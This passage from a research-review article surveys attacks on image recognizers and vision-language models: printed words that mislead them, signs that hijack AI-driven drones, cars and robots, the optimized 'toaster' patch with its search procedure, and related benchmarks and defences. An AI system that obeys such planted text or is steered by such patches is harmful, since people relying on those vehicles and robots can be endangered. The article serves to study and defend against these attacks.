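| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA rows are the most informative because all three models use the same image network, the CLIP network that scored 33.9% when it matched captions by itself. The 34B model reached 84.9% with it. The network's output must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object in most of these pictures, and the largest language model used that information better than the smaller ones did. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models, though, since the 90B Llama did worse than the 34B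 LLaVA, and the 12B Gemma did worse than the 4B one.

Westerhoff and colleagues also asked again with the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" added to the question, and it made almost no difference. The warning is slightly odd because it uses a technical term and doesn't mention the note. Still, the original question was already clear, so a vague request doesn't explain these errors.

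The models that lost no accuracy were CLIP-type models trained on the smallest collections of pictures. They scored between about 73% and 91% whether or not the writing was visible. Presumably they had not yet learned to read, which would fit Park and colleagues' findings. A model that cannot read will appear fully resistant on a test like this one.

### One picture, two questions

In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence that stops a model from reading is no use in a self-driving car, which has to read traffic signs as well as recognize pedestrians. Their test, RIO-Bench, pairs each photograph with two questions, one about an object and one about text that is really in the scene.

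The photographs come from an existing collection of questions about text in pictures, and they also have labels for the objects in them. The object question has the form "Which object is present in the image?", followed by four options. To mislead the model, the researchers print one of the three wrong options on the picture without covering any existing text. The printed word can be close in meaning to the right answer or far from it. For the text question, they print a short phrase that contradicts the right answer, such as "Go" where the real text is "Stop", and place it away from the text the model has to read. This gives four conditions per scene, with 3,166 photographs for testing.

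They then trained the models further in two ways, with 16,000 examples each. In one version, every example was an object question with a misleading word, so ignoring the text always helped. In the other, half the examples were object questions and half were text questions, all with misleading words. The table shows the results for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model. The figures for misleading words are averages across difficulty levels.

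| Model | Object question, no misleading word | Object question, misleading word | Text question, no misleading word | Text question, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, as released | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| 7B, trained to ignore text | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| 7B, trained on both questions | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 13B, as released | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
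| 13B, trained to ignore text | 96.8% | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| 13B, trained on both questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |

A single printed word lowers the released 7B model's accuracy on a plain multiple-choice question by about 20 points, and the 13B model's by 24. Training on object questions alone eliminates this loss but makes the models much worse at reading. Accuracy on ordinary text questions falls from 49.5% to 30.3% for the 7B model and from 54.5% to 15.3% for the 13B model. Training on both object and text questions protects the object answers almost as well, while the 13B model's accuracy on ordinary text questions falls by only 1.3 points and the 7B model's rises slightly.

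One of the researchers' examples shows what went wrong with the text-ignoring version. They had added the word "dell" to a picture of an iMac, and the question was about the writing. The released 7B model answered "dell". The version that had learned to ignore text answered "computer monitor", which correctly describes the object but doesn't answer the question. The version trained on both questions answered "iMac".

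So whether a model should read or ignore the same word in the same picture depends on what the user wants to know. A rule that depends only on the picture treats the word the same way in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. Switching off text heads in CLIP has this problem, as does any other fix inside the image network. In LLaVA, that network processes the picture without the question, so a fix there cannot depend on the question.

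An experiment by Waseda and colleagues supports this. When they retrained only the language part of the 7B model on both kinds of question, it scored 97.8% on object questions with misleading words and 50.0% on the corresponding text questions, nearly as well as the fully retrained version. When they retrained only the image network, the model scored 83.8% and 38.4%, and its text score was lower than before any retraining.

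After training, however, three of the four object scores in the table are slightly higher with a misleading word than without one. For the 7B model trained on both questions, accuracy was 97.4% with no added word and 98.6% with the words closest in meaning to the right answer, which should be the most confusing. A model that ignored the word would score the same either way. A likely explanation is that the printed word always names a wrong option, in both training and the test, so a model can do well by ruling out whichever option is written on the picture. A model that took this shortcut would be using the text as much as before.

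RIO-Bench can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no pictures in which the added word is true. Adding pictures with true stickers, like some of Fort's, would be useful because a model that has learned to rule out the written option might fail on them. It would also be wrong to ignore text whenever the question is about an object. If someone asks whether a jar of white crystals contains salt or sugar, the label is the best evidence in the picture.

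### Defences that take the question into account

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) proposed a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. They first tested which properties of a misleading word affect the model's answer. Blurring the word, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy on 600 attacked pictures only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing its meaning or deleting it raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on untouched pictures. In a second experiment, with 1,810 pictures, they varied whether the word was relevant to the question and whether it was consistent with the picture. Relevance mattered most. For example, if the question is about the colour of a cloth, the name of a colour sways the answer, while an unrelated noun mostly doesn't.

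The defence follows from this:

1. Ask the model which pieces of text in the picture could influence its answer to this particular question.
2. Make two copies of the picture and replace those pieces with words that have nothing to do with the question or the scene, using different words in each copy.
3. Ask the question again for both copies.
4. If the two answers agree, use that answer. If they don't, keep the answer to the original picture.

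The last step protects the model's ability to read. When the question is about a street name and the two copies contain different nonsense names, the answers should differ, and the model's original answer stands. Across four models, the method corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors that misleading text had caused, and it made at most 1.1% of the right answers wrong. It still weakened reading. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, kept about 80% of its earlier performance on ordinary text questions, compared with about 40% when the method used only one edited copy and no comparison.

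QuISE probably also has the salt-and-sugar problem. If both copies of the jar have an irrelevant word on the label, the model may guess "sugar" twice, and QuISE would then overrule a correct label because the two guesses agree. Lu and colleagues found that the method did no harm on photographs of objects that are recognizable without text, but their test doesn't cover this case.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also worked inside the image network. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, they found the heads that handle text without using labelled pictures. They took random directions in each head's output, measured how strongly the parts of the picture with text contributed to each direction, and picked the heads with unusually high scores. Suppressing these heads raised the accuracy of one large version of CLIP from 53.4% to 76.2% on photographs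 with handwritten labels. The group's follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), reports improvements of up to 46.9% for CLIP, with a loss of at most 1% on ordinary pictures.

When Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off such heads in newer vision-language models, accuracy barely changed. On RIO-Bench's object questions with misleading words, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7% and Gemma3-4B from 44.4% to 46.1%, while InternVL3.5-14B stayed at 53.1%. One would expect such small gains if most of the problem now lies in how the language model weights its inputs, as the retraining experiment suggests. Even with a clear question and four options, a single printed word leaves some of these 2025 models right only about half the time.

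### How far the problem has shrunk

The best commercial models do much better, at least with sticky notes. On Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, accuracy fell by under 3 points for GPT-4o and by 8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on the same photographs, and it got 99.1% right. These results suggest that the problem of the apple labelled "iPod" is close to solved.

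Models can do worse when the misleading text is written to suit the particular picture. Lu and colleagues also tested images for which a vision-language model had written such text. GPT-4.1-mini was right for only 54.8% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL for 17.1%. QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy to 76.7%, so the text seems to have caused the error for at least a fifth of the pictures. Asking the model to look for suspicious text before answering lowered its accuracy slightly, from 54.8% to 50.8%. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may be more resistant, but a high score on handwritten notes is not enough to show that.

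*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of picture, made with a font that draws two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading behind them spells another of the same length, such as "HAPPY HUMAN". The font's designer made it to bait AI models while keeping the hidden message readable to people. Ten volunteers, with no time limit, read both phrases correctly in 96% of 300 such images.

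The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, to transcribe all the text. The models read the outlined phrase in 80% to 99% of the images and never got the shaded phrase completely right. The researchers then told the models explicitly that there were two superimposed texts, that one consisted of shading, and that they should ignore the sharp lines and look at the picture as if it were blurred. With these instructions, the best result for the shaded phrase was 1%. Several models returned a second phrase more often, but it was usually unrelated to the one in the picture.

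When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the thin outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of them, so they can read such letters when nothing sharper interferes. Changing the picture helped, as it did with Goodfellow's blurred apple, but changing the request, which the researchers had also tried, did not. "SORRY ROBOT" is a true answer to "what does this say?" but an incomplete answer to "transcribe all the text". On the re-asking test, this is a real failure of recognition, even though every word the model returned at first may have been in the image. The result covers only the reading of one style of font, not the recognition of objects, so it is little evidence of how often these models would mistake a labelled clock for a taxi.

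### A robot that fetched the label

A wrong tag does little harm by itself. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied what happens when a robot acts on one. In their simulator, a household robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. They put a sticker with the object's name where the robot would come across it before the real object.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of those, it took the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife that partly hid the sticker.

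This robot uses CLIP to identify its target. CLIP compares a cropped image of each object with the target's name, and the robot treats the best match as its target if the similarity is at least 0.28. In the researchers' trials without stickers, real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The sticker scored in the same range as a real target, so no threshold would accept real targets and reject the sticker. The robot also stores its decision in a map of the home. In several trials, it moved away for a few seconds after seeing the sticker and then came back to collect it.

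The user's order was clear, since nobody who asks for a cup wants a piece of paper that says "cup". But CLIP, the component that made the mistake, received only a name and a set of cut-out pictures to compare with it. The question was therefore underspecified by the time it reached CLIP, and much of the blame belongs to whoever connected the parts.

The original robot uses a different recognizer that does not respond to written words. The researchers added CLIP to imitate other systems that rely on it, and had also confirmed the weakness in one such system, which can navigate but not pick things up. The 59 trials are the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could find the right object and carry it to its destination without a sticker. Using only these trials isolates the sticker's effect, but the robot failed the other 1,140 even without one.

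### Signs that give orders

The words so far have been names, which could usually be called wrong, but a written order such as "turn left" isn't true or false of anything in the picture. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) studied signs that tell an AI-controlled vehicle what to do. They used a drone that chooses where to make an emergency landing, a drone that searches for a particular object, and a driving system that answers questions about the road before it acts. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team tested the drones in simulators and the driving system on real driving photographs, then tried printed signs on a small robotic car in a university building.

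The table gives the share of pictures for which the system made the decision the attacker wanted. The researchers had not used these pictures to design the signs. They also counted how often the system made the same decision with no sign present.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
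| Search by drone | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

For the robotic car, the rate with GPT-4o rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% or 92.5% with one, depending on where the sign was. The results without a sign are needed to separate the sign's effect from ordinary error. InternVL's decision matched the attacker's in a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, so the sign accounts for about 18 points of its 51.3%, and the rest looks like ordinary error. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign, but with one it made the attacker's decision more often than InternVL did.

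Showing the system a sign with an order on it often failed. In examples from Burbano and colleagues, the driving system read a sign telling it to go on, detected people crossing the street and correctly stopped. The researchers found the successful signs by searching over both wording and appearance, and they can't yet fully explain why appearance makes such a difference. If the system had just read an order and judged it reasonable to obey, changing the sign's colour shouldn't have changed whether it obeyed. People do judge signs partly by colour, since official ones have standard designs, but no colour should persuade a driver to continue towards pedestrians.

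Robots that handle objects have a similar weakness. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tried 20 written messages on a sorting robot, including some that redefined its task and some written as if from someone in charge. They found the robot meaningfully vulnerable to signs that anyone could read. Simple defences reduced the risk considerably, but each had drawbacks.

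A system misled by text may have read every letter correctly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, classifies such cases separately from attacks that disturb the camera image. In its account, the robot reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command it should obey, so the error is not a misclassification of the sign.

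*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) explains why robots should not take orders only from their users and treat all other text as information, even as a remedy for misleading text. A "Do Not Enter" sign should be able to override the user's instruction, and a delivery robot that ignored it because its owner had said "go straight on" would be dangerous. The paper counts text in the scene as helpful if following it leads to a plan that meets the safety requirements.

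That is a sensible engineering rule, but it is based on a sign's effects and leaves out who put the sign there. If a prankster puts a "Do Not Enter" sign outside a pharmacy, the robot's plan is safe, but the robot stops and nobody gets their medicine. Under the intent test, that is a successful attack. A rule that a sign may only make a robot more cautious would have prevented the worst results in Burbano and colleagues' driving test, but it would also let anyone with a marker pen stop the robot.

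Burbano and colleagues reject filtering out all written commands because vehicles need to read stop signs. They ask how a system could determine which signs are legitimate and point out that not all signs stay in one place. Their university says the group plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions and to check that they are safe and fit the robot's task.

Authentication would make a real difference because it would add information that the picture lacks. Suppose a road crew puts up a temporary "Detour" sign on Monday, and on Tuesday a thief puts the same sign in the same spot to send delivery vehicles down an empty lane. Photographs of the two scenes could be identical. A driving system would be right to obey the sign on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, but however good it was at recognizing images, it couldn't distinguish the two cases from the photographs alone.

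## Photographs with several objects, and the toaster sticker

A second object can change a recognizer's answer just as a written word can, and usually nobody put it there to mislead the recognizer. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, typically taken from the search query that found it, even if the picture shows a whole desk or kitchen. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the workers who confirmed the labels were explicitly told to ignore clutter, even if it belonged to another of the thousand classes.

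### One picture, marked twice

One of ImageNet's test photographs shows fruit and vegetables, and its original label is "zucchini". In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) made a new answer key that accepts six labels for this photograph: broccoli, zucchini, cucumber, orange, lemon and banana.

| Classifier's answer | Original key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| zucchini | right | right |
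| banana | wrong | right |
| toaster | wrong | wrong |

Someone who recognized all six foods and named one at random would be marked wrong five times out of six under the original answer key, even though every answer would be correct.

To make the new key, Beyer and colleagues collected suggested labels from several classifiers. A picture kept its original label if all the classifiers agreed with it. For the other pictures, paid crowd raters looked at up to eight suggestions at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The researchers then scored the original key as if it were a classifier, and it got 90.02%. Two classifiers did slightly better, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%. Some of the suggestions came from BiT-L, which may have favoured it a little, but none came from Noisy Student.

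Tsipras and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark every object in a picture and to choose the main one. The workers found at least two objects from ImageNet's classes in 2,156 of 10,000 pictures. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that differed from ImageNet's label. Classifiers' accuracy was more than 10% lower on pictures with several objects, mostly because only one object's name counted as correct. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture.

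Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) also compared classifiers with people in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Over a year, they relabelled pictures from ImageNet and from a later copy of it, and had five trained people take the same thousand-class test as the classifiers. Only the latest models of 2020 did as well as the best of the five. On ImageNet's 590 object classes, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model.

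These projects produced different estimates of how many of ImageNet's test pictures fit several labels. The shares below come from a comparison by Volkov and colleagues, who also made the newest key, in 2026.

| Key | Who judged | Pictures judged | Share with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Crowd raters, five per task | 24,889 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Three experts | 20,000 | 18.3% |
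| Tsipras and colleagues | Crowd workers | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators | 50,000 | 33.3% |

Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to first asking annotators to mark every visible object. Shankar's team found several labels for 30.0% of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024). *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts the share at roughly 40% for the 625 classes it covers. There may be no true figure, since the count depends on how small or hidden an object can be before people stop counting it.

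### What classifiers learn from the key

Beyer and colleagues found that when a picture contains several objects, classifiers choose the original label more often than they would by picking at random among the acceptable labels. More than three quarters of the pictures that contain a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. For pictures originally labeled "desktop computer", a random choice among the acceptable labels would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and even VGG16, a much weaker classifier, matched it 60.0% of the time.

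Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. When a photograph shows a soldier wearing one, people tend to call the military uniform the main object, but the dataset's label is "pickelhaube", and classifiers usually predict that label. The classifiers have probably learned that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmets rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform", so the helmet is the better clue to the label.

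So the classifier is trained to answer a question, though an odd one: which of these things was somebody searching for? If the query was "zucchini", "banana" is the wrong answer even when it correctly names something in the picture. This may also be why the new answer key from Volkov and colleagues raised the scores of multimodal language models much more than those of classifiers trained on ImageNet.

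### How many mistakes were mistakes

By 2022, the best classifiers made few enough mistakes for people to check each one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for a large Google classifier on the 20,000 pictures that Shankar's team had relabelled. Even with several labels allowed per picture, 676 of the classifier's answers counted as wrong, and a panel of five reviewed them all.

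The title refers to a picture of unbaked bagels, labeled "dough", for which the classifier predicted "bagel". In another case, it predicted "taxi" for a car whose only sign of being a taxi was its yellow paint. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up what its taxis look like, and decided that the prediction was correct.

The reviewers struck out 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, because the classifier's answer was correct or arguable or because ImageNet's label was wrong. They judged about 41% of the remaining 378 to be major mistakes, meaning that anyone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. These came to around 154 answers, under a quarter of the original list. In one of them, the classifier took pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. In another mistake, the picture showed a mouse, a desk and a monitor, and the classifier answered "desktop computer"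 although there was no computer in it. A desk and a monitor are usually good evidence for that label, so an association that helps the classifier score well on ImageNet may well have produced this error.

Labels are even less reliable for pictures that every classifier gets wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. By Volkov and colleagues' key, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from the list. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. If a classifier fails on a picture, someone has to check the label before treating the picture as hard, let alone adversarial.

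### Pictures chosen because a classifier failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a whole test out of failures. They wanted unaltered photographs that people can recognize and classifiers get wrong, and they called the collection ImageNet-A. They selected the pictures in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's classes, so that mistaking one for another would be a bad error. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and things that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod".
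2. They downloaded pictures that users of websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with those classes.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They threw the picture out if any crop got the right answer, or if either version gave the right class a probability above 15%.
4. They allowed at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, because some, such as Persian cats taken for lynxes, were very common.
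5. They looked through what was left and kept clear pictures that showed only one class.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. They kept the 8,925 that the classifiers got wrong, cut these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions, and had 80 left after the final check, about one in a thousand of the original pictures. The whole collection has 7,500 pictures.

The last step, the check by hand, matters a good deal. When Guo applied an approximate version of the third step to ImageNet's own test pictures, with no check by hand, 24.1% of the pictures that got through had wrong labels, compared with 6.5% of all the pictures in those 200 classes. For ImageNet-A itself, an annotator who saw none of the models' answers could judge 140 of 200 pictures and found wrong labels on 10% of them. That is about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole, so the check by hand seems to have worked,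 although the other 60 pictures were too unclear to judge.

Ordinary classifiers get about 90% or more on normal pictures of these 200 classes, but in the original tests a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% on ImageNet-A. A larger version got 6.1%, and the best result in the paper was 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people get about 90%. By November 2026, the best of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 of the pictures. If roughly one label in ten is wrong, that score leaves hardly any room for improvement.

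Most of the original answers for these pictures were plainly wrong. Classifiers variously called a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, none of which is true however the question is worded. Some mistakes did start from something real in the scene. Hendrycks and colleagues saw classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, but calling a feeder a hummingbird is still wrong. Each picture also contained only one class that the answer key could have named, so the excuse that applies to the fruit and vegetables doesn't apply here.

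An answer can be clearly wrong, though, without anyone having attacked the system. The people who took the dragonfly photographs presumably just wanted a picture of a dragonfly. Hendrycks and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition, which requires that an attacker designed the input, and then speak of real-world images that someone chooses adversarially. That phrase fairly describes the search, which is what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. Someone who wanted to get a banned picture past a filter could search the same way. But here the researchers did the searching, and each misclassification, considered individually, is an ordinary error.

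The wording also affects how readers interpret the scores. A score of 2% on pictures selected for failure is weak evidence of how often a classifier fails on dragonflies. The first filter is a better guide. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures got through it, though some of those were probably unclear or wrongly tagged.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand small pixel changes. It classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A correctly, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50, so its protection against the usual kind of adversarial example did not help with these photographs.

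By Goodfellow's definition, an input that someone designed to fool a model remains adversarial even when the model answers correctly. The ImageNet-A pictures differed from other photographs only in that certain classifiers got them wrong, so once a classifier gets nearly all of them right, it is hard to say what is still adversarial about them.

### How to make a toaster sticker

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker of their own design on the table, and VGG16 classified the new image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

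Most attacks at the time altered one particular picture very slightly. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work in any scene, and they let it look as strange as it liked. They searched for the sticker p that makes the following average as large as possible:

average of log Pr("toaster" | A(p, x, l, t))

Here x is a picture, l is a place in it, and t is a change to the sticker, such as a rotation or a different size. A(p, x, l, t) is the picture with the changed sticker pasted in that place, and Pr is the probability that the classifier gives to "toaster". The search goes like this:

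1. Pick a training picture, a place and a rotation and size at random.
2. Paste the sticker into the picture accordingly.
3. Work out how each pixel of the sticker affects the probability of "toaster", and adjust the pixels slightly to raise it.
4. Repeat with new random choices, always keeping the same sticker.

The logarithm penalizes a sticker that works only in some scenes. Suppose one sticker gives "toaster" a probability of 50% in each of two pictures, and another gives it 99% in one picture and 1% in the other. Both stickers have an average probability of 50%, but the average logarithm is −0.69 for the first sticker and −2.31 for the second, so the search favors the first sticker.

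The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene. One person can make the sticker, and others can download and print it.

### Size, and a picture of a real toaster

Brown and colleagues made stickers in three ways. They optimized one on five classifiers together and tested it on the same five, optimized others on a single classifier, and optimized others on four classifiers and tested them on the fifth. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster. They tested each of these at various sizes, pasting it at random places into 400 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures per size.

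To work reliably on a classifier it had not been optimized for, a sticker had to cover much more of the picture than attacks tailored to a single image do. In one such attack, other researchers had changed one pixel in each of a set of tiny pictures, about 0.1% of the area, and fooled a classifier on most of them. Their task was easier because they could choose a new pixel for every picture and any wrong answer counted as a success. Brown and colleagues also tried their printed sticker on another company's phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

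The control, a pasted-in picture of a toaster, was much worse than the optimized stickers at getting the answer "toaster".

### Was "toaster" what stood out most?

Brown and colleagues attribute the sticker's effect to the way researchers set up the task. They argue that because a picture may contain several items but only one label counts as true, the network has to learn to detect the most "salient" item, the one that stands out most. The sticker works because it is far more salient to the network than real objects are.

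The relabelling studies support part of this explanation, because the key does reward a classifier for naming only one object. But the object in the key is often not the one that stands out. In nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, most of the crowd workers who saw them for Tsipras and colleagues thought a different object was the main one. Volkov and colleagues concluded that requiring the key to name the dominant object wouldn't settle the matter, because many pictures have several equally prominent objects and people judge prominence differently. The classifiers probably learned something closer to naming the object with the strongest evidence for its label, which in the helmet pictures was not what people noticed first.

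This explanation can also be circular. If "most salient to the network" just means "gets the highest score", then saying that the sticker scored highest because it was the most salient explains nothing. What people notice would be an independent measure of salience. Brown and colleagues made the sticker less conspicuous to people by disguising it as a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. The disguised versions kept much of their effect on the classifier, so that effect evidently doesn't depend on the sticker being as eye-catching as possible to a person.

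Still, people may notice a large, gaudy sticker on a table before they notice the banana. If the task was to label whatever stands out most, "sticker" would arguably have been a correct answer. That is a reasonable defence of leaving out the banana, but it doesn't explain the answer "toaster". The forced choice doesn't justify that answer either, because "banana" was on the list and there was a banana on the table.

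The optimized stickers were much more effective than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, which weakens the defence that the classifier simply identified a toaster in the scene. The ordinary picture is the best case for that defence, because "toaster" is a true answer in a sense, much as people call a painting of a ship a ship. If the classifier were simply identifying the toaster in the scene, a good picture of one should have worked at least as well as the stickers. The optimization must have found something that raises the score for "toaster" more than the appearance of an actual toaster does, and that does not make "toaster" the right answer to any sensible question about the table.

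In this respect, the sticker resembles the dollar signs that made a classifier answer "piggy bank" more than it resembles the note that said "iPod".

Allowing more than one answer would separate the two problems. Brown and colleagues expected that a system which finds and labels every object in a picture would label the sticker as a toaster and leave the other objects alone. They did not test this. Beyer and colleagues tried a related change for classifiers, though not with stickers in mind. They replaced softmax during training with a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, in which the probability of a label with score s is

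1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

When a recognizer decides on each label separately, a label's probability depends only on its own score. If "banana" has a score of 4, its probability is 98.2% whether "toaster" has a score of 0 or 10. With softmax and only those two labels, raising the "toaster" score from 0 to 10 would lower the probability of "banana" from 98.2% to 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that separate decisions also improved accuracy on ordinary pictures in most of their tests, usually by about a percentage point or less.

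If the classifier decided on each label separately, the sticker could no longer displace "banana" just by raising the score for "toaster". The classifier might still report a toaster, which would still be false. The single-label rule can therefore explain why the banana is missing, but whoever designed the sticker is responsible for the false report of a toaster.

An attacker can also manage without a designed pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used real everyday stickers and had a computer search only for the position and angle at which to place them. They tested this mainly on face recognition, then extended it to image retrieval and traffic signs. Like the search behind ImageNet-A, theirs goes through ordinary possibilities until it finds one on which the system fails, but somebody then puts the sticker there. A child who happened to put the same sticker in the same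 place would cause the same mistake, but nobody would call it an attack.

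## Recognizers that answer from texture or from a copyright tag

An object's surface is harder to separate from the object than a note is from an apple or a sticker from a table. Every photograph of a cat shows its fur or skin as well as its outline, so a classifier trained on photographs may recognize cats by either. Its answers will usually be the same either way, because the surface and the outline usually belong to the same animal.

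For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard image networks at the time. The best-known picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top three answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri" (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and "black swan" (9.6%).

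### Making a cat with elephant skin

The researchers made 1,280 such pictures, in four steps:

1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, such as cats, clocks, bottles and trucks.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, this was typically a patch of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no surface of their own, so for bottles they used pictures full of bottles.
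3. They replaced any picture that one of four ImageNet classifiers got wrong, so that each cue was recognizable by itself.
4. They combined the objects with the textures by style transfer, a technique that keeps the contours of one picture and repaints it with the surface patterns of another. They made five pictures for every pairing of an object category with a texture category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The same four classifiers also labeled the pictures, and the researchers converted the classifiers' ImageNet labels into the 16 categories.

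| Who answered | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial share of the pictures was hard for both people and classifiers, and their answers to those often matched neither.

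### Whether "elephant" is wrong

The researchers counted both answers as correct and wrote in the instructions, "There is no right or wrong answer". Even so, researchers usually call this result a texture bias, which makes "elephant" sound like a mistake. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), who reused the pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, point out that either label, or both together, would be correct based on the information in the picture.

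The picture's origin doesn't determine the correct answer either, because a computer made it by combining a photograph of a cat with a photograph of elephant skin. "Cat" wins the human-agreement test by a wide margin, but the test only measures which cue people prefer. "Elephant" becomes an error once someone specifies that the question is about shape, but a customs officer looking for illegal animal skins would want that answer.

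Geirhos and colleagues argue that recognizers relying on shape should cope better with bad conditions, because rain, snow and other kinds of noise easily distort an object's texture but leave its shape fairly stable. That's a good practical reason to want a different classifier, but it doesn't make "elephant" a false answer to the question in this experiment.

Gavrikov and colleagues also gave explicit instructions to two more groups of ten people. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the original group had. The group told to ignore the shape still named it in about 70% of the answers that matched either cue. They gave the wrong answer, "cat", more often than the right one, even though the question was clear.

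### Asking for the shape or the texture

Vision-language models can take instructions like these too. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the pictures to a range of these models with a neutral question, "Which option best describes the image?", and a list of the 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 52.9% to 73.8% matched the shape, depending on the model. Most models favored shape more than the version of CLIP that many of them use to process images, whose figure was about 60%.

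The researchers then asked specifically for the shape or the texture. They also had a language model write new prompts, using feedback on how its earlier ones had performed. Changing only the wording moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's share of shape answers between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the model recognized either the shape or the texture. The researchers searched for prompts on the same pictures they used for the final scores, so these figures show that suitable wording exists, but a user's first attempt may have less effect.

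By the re-asking test, some of the "elephant" answers therefore came from a loosely worded question. But even with the wording that most favored shape, 28% of the matching answers still named the texture. As with people, a clear instruction shifts the models' preference without removing it.

The models also gave little sign of a second answer. The three that the researchers could inspect put nearly all the probability on a single option. In one, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two options for only 17.7% of the pictures. A user who gets a confident "elephant" can't tell that a different question might have produced "cat".

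### Where the preference comes from

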